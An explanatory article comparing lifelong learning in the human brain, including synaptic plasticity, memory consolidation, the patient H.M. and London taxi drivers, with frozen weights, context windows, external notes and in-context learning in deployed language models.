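# Lifelong learning in the human brain compared with frozen weights and in-context learning in deployed AI models

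## What does it mean for a person to keep learning and a model to be frozen?

Lifelong learning is the capacity of people to pick up new knowledge and skills at any age. It depends on lasting changes in the connections between nerve cells, which continue from infancy to old age. Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A company trains a model on an enormous amount of text and other data, then stops the training and releases the result. The released model can still adjust to what a user types, and the software around it can save notes for later, but in most cases everyday use doesn't change the model itself.

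### Weights, training and release

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly activity in one unit affects the next. Together the weights determine how the model responds to any input. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, gives an estimate of a trillion weights for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

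The weights start out as random numbers. In the first and longest stage of training, a program gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction better. It repeats this over trillions of words. Whatever the model learns about French grammar or a programming language is spread across the weights, and nobody writes the rules into it. Developers then add rounds of training, some of which reward answers that human raters prefer.

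The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing fixes the model's weights before evaluation, so the public gets the same model that testers examined. A user who tells a chatbot that it did well doesn't change its weights. The publication Transformer describes this as partly a safeguard, since malicious users could otherwise teach the chatbot to be racist. Developers also freeze weights because training a network on something new tends to damage what it could do before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

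### The context window and stored notes

A model's context window is the text and other input it can take into account at one time. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, could take in about 2 million tokens, which Transformer estimated to be about 25 novels.

Within that window, a model can do something that looks much like learning. Suppose a user pastes in three customer complaints, each with the company's label, and then a fourth with no label. The model will usually label the fourth in the same style, even if the company made up the labels last week. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples or instructions in the context window without any change to its weights. The examples are input, like the digits someone types into a calculator, which change the answer but not the calculator. OpenAI's GPT-3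 first demonstrated the ability in 2020.

In-context learning is short-lived. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described co-writing essays with a model, passage by passage. The first few drafts would be bad, but after Patel rewrote them by hand and showed the model the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph could be good. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about Patel's style.

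Companies work around this with external memory, meaning notes, files or other data that a system saves and later puts back into the context window. When a chatbot greets a returning user by name, the software has looked the name up, and the weights haven't changed. The Oxford group points out that someone can therefore delete a stored document that turns out to be harmful, whereas nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

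### Synapses

The brain's nearest counterpart to a weight is the strength of a synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. At a typical synapse, the first cell fires and releases chemicals across a tiny gap, which make the second cell more or less likely to fire. The stronger the synapse, the larger this effect. Activity can change a synapse's strength, and neuroscientists call lasting changes of this kind synaptic plasticity. The inventors of artificial neural networks borrowed this idea, though synapses and weights change by different rules.

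People act and learn with the same synapses, often at the same time, and they have no stage of life in which they only use what they have already learned. Their brains also change over many timescales. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that some synaptic changes operate over milliseconds and others over a lifetime, and that memory for particular events also covers a wide span, from under a minute upward. Models instead have a sharp division between the present context and the weights, and by default nothing in the context changes the weights.

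### Learning during use

Continual learning is learning that goes on during use and leaves lasting changes, in the weights or elsewhere in the system. People do it without trying. For AI agents, which are models running inside software that lets them open files, run programs and carry out tasks, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains a definition that makes plain what freezing takes away. Let θ be the weights, s everything that the system saves outside them, and e some new experience. One step of learning is then an update U:

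U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁)

With frozen weights it becomes:

U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

The experience does not change the weights, so anything the agent gains from it has to be stored in s, as notes, scripts and saved instructions.

Researchers disagree about which kinds of adaptation in AI models count as continual learning. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues include three levels: adaptation within a session, adaptation through an external store, and change in the system's own parameters (mainly its weights). The Oxford group uses the term only for changes in the weights. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* treats it as a matter of degree. An agent is an effective continual learner to the extent that it keeps making updates that persist, gains something useful from them efficiently, and does not lose earlier abilities.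 On that view, a very long context counts as continual learning, but less so than a weight change that persists indefinitely. A broad definition seems better for comparing models with people, because restricting the term to weight changes assumes, without testing it, that notes can't do what synapses do.

"Frozen" can also mislead, because it can describe a whole system or only its weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system frozen only if it does not adapt in any way, so that the same input has the same range of possible answers for every user on every day. A chatbot with a memory feature is not frozen in their sense, even if its weights are.

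### Six months on one code base

At a hypothetical freight company, billing runs on a million lines of code written over fifteen years. A new engineer and an AI agent start work on the system on the same Monday. Neither has seen the code before, because it has never been public. The agent consists of a model with frozen weights, tools for reading files and running tests, and a folder where it can keep notes.

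Both spend the first day on a bug that makes some invoices a cent short. Both find that it happens because the system stores prices in tenths of a cent and one old module rounds them twice.

| | What the engineer keeps | Where | What the agent keeps | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a day | The story of the bug and a rough map of a few folders; many details soon fade | Synapses | Until the session ends, the exact text of the files it opened; after that, half a page about rounding | Context window, then notes |
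| After a week | The main modules, and whom to ask about them | Synapses, plus a notebook | Several pages of notes, which the software loads each morning | Notes, and the context window during work |
| After six months | Command of the system, including hunches about which changes will break something | Synapses, with the notebook as a backup | Hundreds of notes and some scripts, of which the software retrieves a few for any given task | Notes, and the context window during work; the weights are as they were on the first Monday |

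On the first afternoon the agent is arguably ahead of the engineer, since its context holds every line it opened, word for word. But the whole system won't fit there. At roughly ten tokens to a line, a million lines come to 10 million tokens, five times what Gemini 1.5 Pro could take. The agent keeps whatever else it learns about the system in a notes folder, while the engineer keeps it mostly in memory. If someone deletes the folder after six months, the agent has to start learning the system again, whereas an engineer who loses a notebook is only inconvenienced.

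Familiarity with a codebase helps an engineer a great deal. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve issues in code belonging to METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The comparison covers only a handful of issues, and the contractors may have differed from the maintainers in more than familiarity, but the gap is large. Familiarity also takes time to build. In software projects that researchers have tracked, developers' output kept rising for a few months in small and medium projects and for up to a year in a large one.

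An agent with frozen weights begins every session somewhat like a contractor with a handover file, so its work depends heavily on what the file contains. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement the two had worked hard to make, because the summary it carried forward had left out the reason for the change. Notes can also turn up in tasks where they don't apply. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), which deals with coding agents that revise their own written instructions, gives the example of a repair rule for one kind of bug that later appears in the prompts for quite different bugs. In the freight company, the advice about double rounding might turn up while the agent is sorting delivery dates.

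Patel thinks this sort of loss is what keeps models from replacing employees, and compared it to teaching the saxophone through written notes. One student tries to play and fails, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from those instructions. Patel's evidence is mostly personal experience with mid-2025 models on small jobs around a podcast, and Patel has since changed the accompanying forecast. In June 2025 Patel put even odds on AI learning on the job as well as a person does by 2032. In November 2026 Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Later that month Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still held that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. Patel's example was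 that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but cannot do the job of Patel's video editor.

Besides giving an agent good notes, its developers could train its weights on what happened at the freight company. The results in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggest that such training can improve how an agent uses its stored experience. But when the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend surveyed the field in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updated itself through everyday use as a brain does. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) still describe changing weights after deployment as a subject of research.

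### One version, many successors

"Frozen" describes one released version of a model. Developers keep training and periodically release a successor with different weights. Suppose that happens in the fourth month at the freight company. Like a new engineer inheriting a predecessor's notebook, the new version takes over the notes folder. It may well be a better programmer, but its weights contain nothing about tenths of a cent unless its developer had the company's code or the agent's sessions to train on.

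Some of what users teach a model can reach its successor, because developers may collect feedback and train on it, but it arrives late and mixed with what other users taught. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count new releases as continual learning because they don't adapt to experience continuously and autonomously. That is reasonable for releases months apart, but harder to defend as the gap shrinks. According to Wilf-Townsend, the coding company Cursor updates the model behind its Tab feature several times a day. Each version is frozen, but a series of versions trained on its own users' behavior starts to resemble a single learner.

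### Why the comparison matters

Natural selection shaped the human brain long before aircraft or software existed, yet people now design aircraft and write software. Writers on AI use this as evidence that capabilities can generalize far beyond the conditions that produced them. Some also argue that capabilities generalize further than values do. In the researcher Steven Byrnes's paraphrase of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on AI risk, "Evolution made humans, and humans don't care about inclusive genetic fitness", which is roughly success in passing on one's genes. But people gain much of their ability to design aircraft and write software after birth, through years of practice and teaching that change their synapses, so anyone who reasons from people to models has to say what in a model corresponds to those years. If it is training, a released model resembles an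 adult who has stopped learning, and its abilities at release are close to all it will have. If the context window and notes can serve the same purpose, its abilities may keep expanding during use while its weights stay fixed. If only changing the weights can, human history is better evidence about models whose weights change during use than about the frozen ones most people use now.

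## How does the adult brain turn experience into lasting skill?

Practice changes the brain's synapses in stages. The first takes seconds or minutes, the next takes hours, and the last can take years and seems to happen partly during sleep.

### From the synapse to the neocortex

In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo described an experiment on anesthetized rabbits. They sent short bursts of rapid electrical pulses down a nerve pathway into the hippocampus, a curled structure deep in each side of the brain, and then tested the pathway with single pulses. The receiving cells responded more strongly than they had before the bursts, and the effect lasted for hours. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation, and it is the best-studied form of synaptic plasticity.

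At many of these synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical called glutamate, which acts on two kinds of receptor in the receiving cell. AMPA receptors carry the ordinary signal. A magnesium ion blocks NMDA receptors, which open fully only if glutamate arrives while the receiving cell is already active. Calcium then flows in and triggers reactions that add AMPA receptors to the synapse, so the next signal has a larger effect. The synapse therefore strengthens when both cells are active together, which is roughly what storing an association requires. Other patterns of activity weaken it.

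The early strengthening fades within a few hours unless the cell makes new proteins and rebuilds the synapse. This is the first part of consolidation, and it happens inside individual cells. When researchers give animals drugs that block protein production around the time of training, the animals learn the task and remember it shortly afterwards, but often fail it the next day.

A slower process, systems consolidation, involves whole regions of the brain. According to the review *To update or to create?*, recalling the details of a recent event depends heavily on the hippocampus. With repeated recall, the memory comes to involve both the hippocampus and part of the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) behind the forehead, and the gist may be enough for most purposes. Systems consolidation usually takes at least a month in rodents and a few years in people, according to Science News'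 *Rats take fast route to remembering*.

The leading explanation is replay. When a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus called place cells fire in sequence, each at its own spot. Later, while the rat rests or sleeps, the cells repeat the sequence about 20 times faster. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, point out that this speed fits the firing into a time window that favors synaptic change, and lets the brain repeat one event many times in a single sleep. When experimenters disrupt the bursts of hippocampal activity that carry the replay, rats consolidate memories much less, so replay is probably a cause of consolidation. Nearly all of this evidence comes from rodents, because researchers can rarely record from single cells in people.

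Replay favors routes that led to a reward, and it sometimes joins pieces of separate journeys into a shortcut the rat has never taken. Memories also don't simply move out of the hippocampus for good, contrary to older accounts. *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?* cites rats whose memory of an experience had stopped depending on the hippocampus. When the rats returned to the place where they had formed the memory, it became specific to that place again, which suggests the hippocampus was involved again.

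### Facts, events and skills

Much of what neuroscientists know about the hippocampus began with one patient. In 1953, a surgeon treated a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy, known as H.M., by removing much of the hippocampus and some neighboring tissue from both sides of his brain. The seizures became far rarer, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events and learned hardly any new facts. He told researchers, "Every day is alone in itself" (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968, *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome*).

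The neuropsychologist Brenda Milner asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while seeing it and his hand only in a mirror, which tends to send the hand the wrong way. He practiced for 30 trials over three days, according to an open textbook from AtlanticOER. Milner recalled in a 2013 AAAS conference abstract that he learned at a normal rate, but on the last trial was unaware of ever having done the task before.

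Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) later tested H.M. and other patients with memory loss on the same kind of task (*Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*). H.M. did seven trials on each of three successive days (Macmillan, *Implicit memory without explicit memory*). He came back after a week, after 15 days and after nearly a year, and still had the skill at the end. The patients also transferred the skill to a different pattern as well as healthy people did, so they had learned more than how to trace one star. Findings like these led psychologists to separate declarative memory, which holds facts and events, from the memory behind skills and habits, which relies on other parts of the brain.

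A deployed model resembles H.M. in that both keep what they learned before a certain date and can follow a current conversation but later lose it. However, H.M.'s remaining synapses kept changing, whereas a model with frozen weights would start the fourth day of mirror drawing as it started the first, unless its software had saved notes. H.M. even learned a few facts when daily life repeated them often enough. Five years after the operation, he moved with his parents to a house he had never seen, and he could later draw its floor plan from memory, even three years after leaving it. The frozen model has one advantage over H.M., which is that its software can store a new fact after a single exposure.

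H.M. may also have acquired only part of a skill. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, divide skill into acuity, the precision with which a chosen movement is carried out, and knowledge of which movement to choose. Testers told H.M. what to do at every session, so the instructions may have supplied the knowledge while practice improved only his acuity. His results on a maze that he traced by touch fit this reading, since he got faster with practice but made as many errors as before. Real skills need both parts. The freight company's engineer, for instance, has to know which module to change as well as how to type fluently.

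How he learned even the mirror drawing is still somewhat puzzling. In healthy people, the unconscious process that corrects movement errors hinders them when a mirror reverses what they see, and *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* found that this effect weakens only gradually over several days of practice.

### Why the brain has a fast learner and a slow one

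Complementary learning systems theory is the best-known explanation of why the brain has a hippocampus even though the neocortex can learn a floor plan without much of one. *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (McClelland, 2013) traces the theory to a 1995 paper that McClelland wrote with Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly. In this theory, the neocortex slowly builds up general knowledge from many experiences. The hippocampus records individual experiences quickly and then feeds them back to the neocortex a little at a time.

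The three researchers argued for this division with a small artificial neural network that David Rumelhart had designed. Given a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", the network had to switch on the right completions, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". They trained it on a set of true statements about plants and animals, going through the set 500 times and adjusting the weights slightly after each statement. Between input and output, the network had to represent each concept as a pattern of activity across eight units. These patterns were almost random at first. After 200 passes the network had separated plants from animals, and after 500 it had also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish.

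These patterns let the network generalize. If it learns only that a sparrow is a bird, while it continues to practice the old statements, it gives "sparrow" a pattern close to those for "robin" and "canary". It then correctly answers that a sparrow can fly, without having been trained on that fact.

Next the researchers gave the trained network an awkward case, the penguin, which is a bird but can swim and cannot fly. In focused learning, the network saw only the penguin facts, again and again. In interleaved learning, it saw them mixed in with all the old statements. Both methods used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

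With focused learning, the network learned the penguin facts much sooner, but it also began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish do swim, but its answers about other birds became much worse, which is a small-scale example of catastrophic forgetting. With interleaved learning, the network learned the penguin facts slowly, even per presentation of those facts, but with barely any damage to what it already knew.

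This interference happens because the network stores what it learns about different birds in the same weights. When it learns that penguins can't fly, the weight changes also affect what it has learned about robins, and only further practice on robins counteracts this. Giving each concept separate units would prevent the damage, but then what the network had learned about robins would not help it learn about sparrows.

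New learning interferes with old memories much less in people than in neural networks. In a classic experiment, participants learned word pairs such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", then learned new pairs with the same first words, such as "locomotive" and "banana". After mastering the second list, they could still recall more than half of the first. A neural network on a similar task lost nearly all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right.

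There is another reason for the slow learner to be slow, and it is a matter of statistics. Suppose a weight w has to track the average of some quantity x that varies from one experience to the next. After each experience the network updates it by

w ← w + ε(x − w)

where ε is the learning rate. If ε is 1, w simply equals the latest x, so one odd experience wipes out everything before it. If ε is 0.01, each experience moves w a hundredth of the way, and w settles near an average over roughly the last hundred experiences. A small learning rate gives a more accurate picture of the world in general, but it's useless for remembering what happened this morning.

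People sometimes have to learn from a single experience. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of someone who narrowly escapes a lion at a watering hole and must learn to avoid the place without needing several more encounters. In the theory, the hippocampus makes this possible by giving each experience its own pattern of active cells, even when two experiences are very similar, so that a new memory hardly disturbs the old ones. Part of the pattern, such as the sight of the watering hole, can then bring back the rest. Replay later mixes the memory with others and trains the neocortex on the mixture, much as the researchers mixed penguins with robins.

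Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare a language model's in-context learning, combined with a long-term store, to the hippocampus, and gradual changes to its weights to the neocortex. By that analogy, the freight company's coding agent has a fast store that keeps filling up, but its slow learner, the weights, stopped changing at release. It has nothing like replay to transfer the store's contents into the weights.

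### When new knowledge fits the old

An experiment on rats showed that the neocortex can sometimes absorb something new quickly, contrary to what the 1995 theory implied. In *Schemas and memory consolidation* (2007), Dorothy Tse and colleagues trained rats to link each of six food flavors, such as banana or bacon, to the place in a small arena where they could find more of that food. The rats needed about a month to learn the six pairs.

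The researchers then introduced two new flavors with two new places, and the rats learned each pair in one trial. Science News reported that they remembered the pairs for at least two weeks. Rats that moved to an unfamiliar arena did not learn new pairs this quickly, so the advantage came from knowing the particular arena rather than from general skill at such tasks. When the researchers destroyed the hippocampus just before the new pairs appeared, the rats learned them badly. When they destroyed it two days afterwards, the memory survived, so it had apparently stopped depending on the hippocampus within 48 hours, a process that normally takes a rat a month or more.

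Researchers dispute exactly what happened in those two days. One interpretation is that cells in the neocortex stabilized their own trace of the memory, and the memory did not move between regions. The experimenters rejected this in *Does assimilation into schemas involve systems or cellular consolidation?* (2008), citing their original data, but they also listed further experiments needed to settle the question. Later work makes fast learning in the neocortex more plausible under either interpretation. In *Prior fear learning enables the rapid assimilation of new fear memories*, two areas of the neocortex seemed to record a frightening event immediately if the animal had already experienced a similar one.

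McClelland returned to Rumelhart's network to test whether the theory could accommodate the rat results. The 1995 simulation had tested only a fact that clashed with what the network knew. This time he trained the network on either a new bird that flew or a new bird that swam and did not fly. It learned about the flying bird quickly and without damage to its other knowledge, though the learning rate was as small as before. It still needed slow, interleaved training to learn about the swimming bird. In their 2016 revision of the theory, Kumaran and colleagues therefore replaced the claim that the neocortex learns slowly with the claim that its speed depends on how well new information fits what it has already learned.

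The revised theory also gives the hippocampus a role in generalization, which the original theory left to the neocortex. People can link separate experiences within minutes (after seeing A with B, and B with C, they connect A with C), and the hippocampus seems to help them do it. In the revised theory, the hippocampus may also replay some memories more than others. A child who meets one vicious dog after many friendly ones should give that encounter more weight than a single friendly one, and extra replay would help with this.

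Prior knowledge also speeds up human learning. *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory* lists experiments in which people better remembered faces, houses, film clips and other material that fitted what they already knew. An engineer who knows the billing system well probably benefits in the same way. The double-rounding bug is puzzling in the first week, but after six months a similar bug is familiar, and hearing about it once may be enough to remember it.

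### Does consolidation help people generalize?

Consolidation seems to protect old knowledge while adding new. *Why the Brain Consolidates* (Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that it also improves knowledge by discarding some of it, a process the paper calls predictive forgetting. When someone first sees a cat, the brain can't yet tell which details matter, so it stores the lighting and the furniture along with the shape of the ears. Offline, it can gradually drop the details that don't help it predict anything.

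Their argument starts from a result in learning theory about the generalization gap, the difference between how well a system does on the examples it learned from and how well it does on new ones. Let X be the input, Z the stored memory of it, and Y the outcome that the memory should predict. If Δ is the gap and n the number of examples, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

Δ ≤ √((I(X; Z | Y) + C) / n)

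The term I(X; Z | Y) measures how much the memory still contains about the input, such as the lighting around the cat, once the outcome is known. C measures how much the system that turns inputs into memories has absorbed from the particular examples. If the two terms add up to 9 and consolidation reduces the sum to 4, the limit on the gap shrinks by a third. To get the same improvement without forgetting anything, the learner would need 2.25 times as many examples.

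Fountas and colleagues argue that an animal can't store only the useful part of an experience from the start, because it needs the details right away, before it can know which ones will matter. They therefore separate a waking phase that records a lot from an offline phase that compresses the record. Processing a stored memory without looking at the original input again cannot add information about that input, according to a theorem of information theory. But it can still discard the wrong information, so the process also has to preserve what predicts the outcome.

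They tested the idea in three kinds of simulation: a simple model of the neocortex, a more biologically realistic network, and language models that compressed the stored results of processing their context. In all three, the compression steps reduced the information that memories held about the input and increased the information they held about the outcome. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that brains use it. A lower ceiling on the generalization gap also does not by itself prove that the gap is smaller. The theory predicts how patterns of brain activity should change over time, which researchers could check with repeated scans.

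If offline processing strips away detail and leaves the general pattern, people might discover hidden rules more often after sleep. Ullrich Wagner, Jan Born and colleagues tested this in *Sleep inspires insight* (2004). Participants transformed strings of eight digits step by step, using two simple rules, to reach a final answer. Nobody told them that the second result always matched the final answer. Anyone who noticed this could skip most of the work. After initial practice, one group slept for eight hours, another stayed awake through the night and a third through the day. When they returned to the task, 13 of the 22 sleepers found the shortcut, compared with 5 of 22 in each of the other groups.

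Later experiments also found that sleep can help, but their results differ on which stage matters. In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (2021), Célia Lacaux and colleagues used a version of the same task with a 20-minute rest instead of a night's sleep. Of those who spent at least 15 seconds in the lightest stage of sleep, 83% found the shortcut, compared with 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who went on to a deeper stage. In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments in a perceptual insight task* (2025), Anika Löwe and colleagues used a different task and reported nearly the reverse, with insight most common among those who reached the deeper stage. The groups in these experiments are small. A few seconds of dozing can hardly involve the long replay that consolidation theories describe, so the original result may be real but have little to do with consolidation.

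The evidence that sleep improves motor skills is mixed. The review *Neurophysiological Basis of Sleep's Function on Memory and Cognition* describes experiments in which people typed a short sequence of keys, such as 4-3-1-2-4, as fast as they could in 30-second blocks, and concludes that sleep benefits this kind of learning. But when Steven Pan and Timothy Rickard combined 34 papers in *Sleep and motor learning* (2015), they found no evidence that sleep enhances motor learning once they allowed for factors such as fatigue at the end of practice and the time of day of the test. People who had slept still did relatively better than people who had stayed awake, though not in every type of experiment.

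### Four years on the streets of London

Most experiments that scan people's brains before and after training last weeks or months, but professional skills take years to develop. Trainee taxi drivers in London give researchers a rare chance to study that longer process. To get a license, a trainee must learn about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station and thousands of places of interest, then pass a series of exams. This process, known as "the Knowledge", usually takes three to four years.

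Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring "the Knowledge" of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, scanned the brains and tested the memory of 79 male trainee taxi drivers at the start of their training, along with 31 men who were not training. Three to four years later, they scanned and tested 39 trainees who had qualified, 20 who had not, and all 31 controls again. The three groups were similar at the start in age, schooling, estimated intelligence, memory and brain structure.

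By the second round, every man who had qualified had more gray matter in the rear part of his hippocampus. The researchers found no change in the trainees who had failed or in the controls. The successful trainees had also studied about twice as much, 35 hours a week against 17. Their average age was 38, so the change was not a late stage of childhood development.

However, the men were not randomly assigned to pass or fail, and those who kept going may have had brains that changed more easily, as Woollett and Maguire acknowledge. The extra volume might be new connections, new nerve cells or supporting cells, and a scan can't show which. Volume also may not be a reliable measure of knowledge. Trainees who failed outperformed the controls at judging distances between London landmarks by as much as those who passed did, so they had learned a good deal about the city without any growth that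 the scanner could detect.

Gaining the new skill seems to have weakened another kind of memory. Half an hour after copying a complicated figure, the qualified men redrew it from memory less accurately than the controls did, though they had shown no such weakness at the start. *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, an earlier comparison of experienced drivers with other people, found that the drivers were worse at learning pairs of words and had less gray matter in the front part of the hippocampus. This part was smaller in those who had been driving longer. Learning London may have left the drivers with less capacity for learning certain other things, but it did not erase what they already knew, as focused training did in Rumelhart's network.

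### What gets harder with age and what fades

Adults cannot learn everything as well as children can, and the usual example is the grammar of a second language. For *A critical period for second language acquisition* (2018), Joshua Hartshorne, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker collected answers to an online grammar quiz from about 670,000 English speakers. Older learners have often had fewer years of practice, so the researchers built a statistical model to separate the effect of age from the effect of experience. They estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays nearly constant until age 17.4 and then declines steadily. Because full mastery takes many years, people who started after about age 10 to 12 rarely reached native level.

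That age is later than most researchers had expected, and the sharp break is contested. Frans van der Slik and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in *Critical Period Claim Revisited* (2021) and argued for a more gradual decline that differs between types of learner. Even if the break is real, 17 or 18 is also when many people leave school and start work, so the cause need not be in the brain. People can also keep learning after the rate declines, and plenty take up a language at 40 and become fluent, though they still make mistakes.

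Skills also fade without use. Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 53 studies in *Factors that influence skill decay and retention* (1998) and found almost no loss within a day of training. After more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to roughly the bottom tenth of the original group. Physical skills declined less than mental ones, which fits H.M.'s success with the mirror after nearly a year. The brain changes in taxi drivers may also be reversible. Woollett and Maguire mention that retired drivers show the opposite pattern to working ones in both brain volume and memory tests, though this evidence comes from comparing different men rather than following the same men into retirement.

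Frozen weights do not decay with disuse. A model that nobody has asked about Portuguese grammar for a year can answer questions about it as well as on the day of its release, while a person who learned Portuguese but spoke only English that year will need to review the grammar.

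## What can a model learn while its weights stay fixed?

Customers can often teach a model with frozen weights only through its context window. According to OpenAI's reference page for GPT-6 Astra, one of its leading 2026 models, the model has a context window of about a million tokens and can search files, but OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for it, which would change the weights through further training on chosen examples. A company that wants GPT-6 Astra to follow its billing rules has to include those rules in the context window.

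### How a transformer uses earlier text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. The software splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then changes these lists step by step, and the last layer yields a prediction of the next token. One part of each layer, the feedforward network, works on each token separately. The other part, attention, is the only one that moves information between tokens.

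In attention, the layer multiplies each token's list by three tables of weights and gets three new lists: a query, a key and a value. The key works like the label on a folder, and the value like the folder's contents. To process token j, the layer compares its query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then mixes their values according to how well the keys match:

outputⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ vᵢ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qⱼ · kᵢ) / Σₘ exp(qⱼ · kₘ)

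Here q · k is a number that is larger when the query and the key are more alike. The fraction, called the softmax, turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The formula leaves out a scaling factor. Each layer has many attention heads, which do this calculation in parallel with different weights.

The weights are the same for every text, but the keys and values depend on the text. The software stores the keys and values of every token so far and uses them to process later tokens. During a session, this store holds what the model learns from the context. Companies can also keep the store for a while and reuse it for requests that begin with the same text. OpenAI charges $10 for a million tokens of new input to GPT-6 Astra, but $1 if it can reuse a saved store. The software can rebuild a discarded store from the text, but if the text is also gone, what the model learned from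 it is lost.

### Heads that copy and heads that carry a task

The simplest learned rule for using context is to continue a pattern the way it went before. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies attention heads that follow this rule, called induction heads. If a contract introduces a supplier named Marlow Vance and "Marlow" appears again a page later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Vance" next, even if the name never occurred in training.

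Predicting "Vance" after the second "Marlow" takes two attention heads in different layers. At the first "Vance", a head in an earlier layer adds a record that the previous token was "Marlow". At the second "Marlow", the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "Vance" and raises its probability. The rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] works for any A and B, including random tokens.

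Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared during a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, in-context learning improved at that time instead. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers noted that the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

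However, learning a task from examples differs from predicting the 500th token. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, another type of attention head whose output represents a whole task, such as giving the opposite of a word. If researchers copy that output into the model as it processes a prompt with scrambled examples, the model is more likely to give the right answer.

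Yin and Steinhardt gave 12 models ten examples of a task followed by a new case, and disabled either induction heads or function vector heads. They excluded heads that behave like both types from the comparison. In models with over a billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, while disabling function vector heads made accuracy much worse. Many function vector heads had started as induction heads earlier in training, and none had changed in the other direction, so the copying that induction heads do may be a step toward the more abstract ability of function vector heads.

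Copying still matters when the task is to continue a sequence. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), two small models that had learned to predict artificial sequences did no better than chance once the experimenters disabled their induction heads. The largest model in either experiment has 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, so today's leading models may use other mechanisms as well.

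### One step of learning inside a fixed layer

Copying can't explain how a model works out a numerical rule and applies it to a new number. Perhaps attention can do the same arithmetic as training. Most training uses gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y = wx, and give it two examples, 1→2 and 2→4. Half the sum of the squared errors is

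L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its slope is Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. If w starts at 0, the slope is −(1×2 + 2×4) = −10. A step with a learning rate of 0.2 changes the weight to

w = 0 + 0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 2

so the model now answers 6 for the input 3.

An attention layer can get the same answer without changing any weight. Leave out the softmax, which gives what researchers call linear attention, and treat each example as one token that holds both x and y. Set the layer's weights so that an example's key is x, its value is 0.2 × y, and the query is the new input. For the input 3, the layer adds up value × key × query over the examples:

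(0.2×2) × 1 × 3 + (0.2×4) × 2 × 3 = 1.2 + 4.8 = 6

Gradient descent adds up the examples and then multiplies by 3, while attention multiplies each example by 3 and then adds. With the examples 1→3 and 2→6, the same attention layer outputs 9. If the examples are deleted, the sum has no terms and the layer outputs 0. The one-weight model would still output 6 after its examples were deleted, because its weight has changed.

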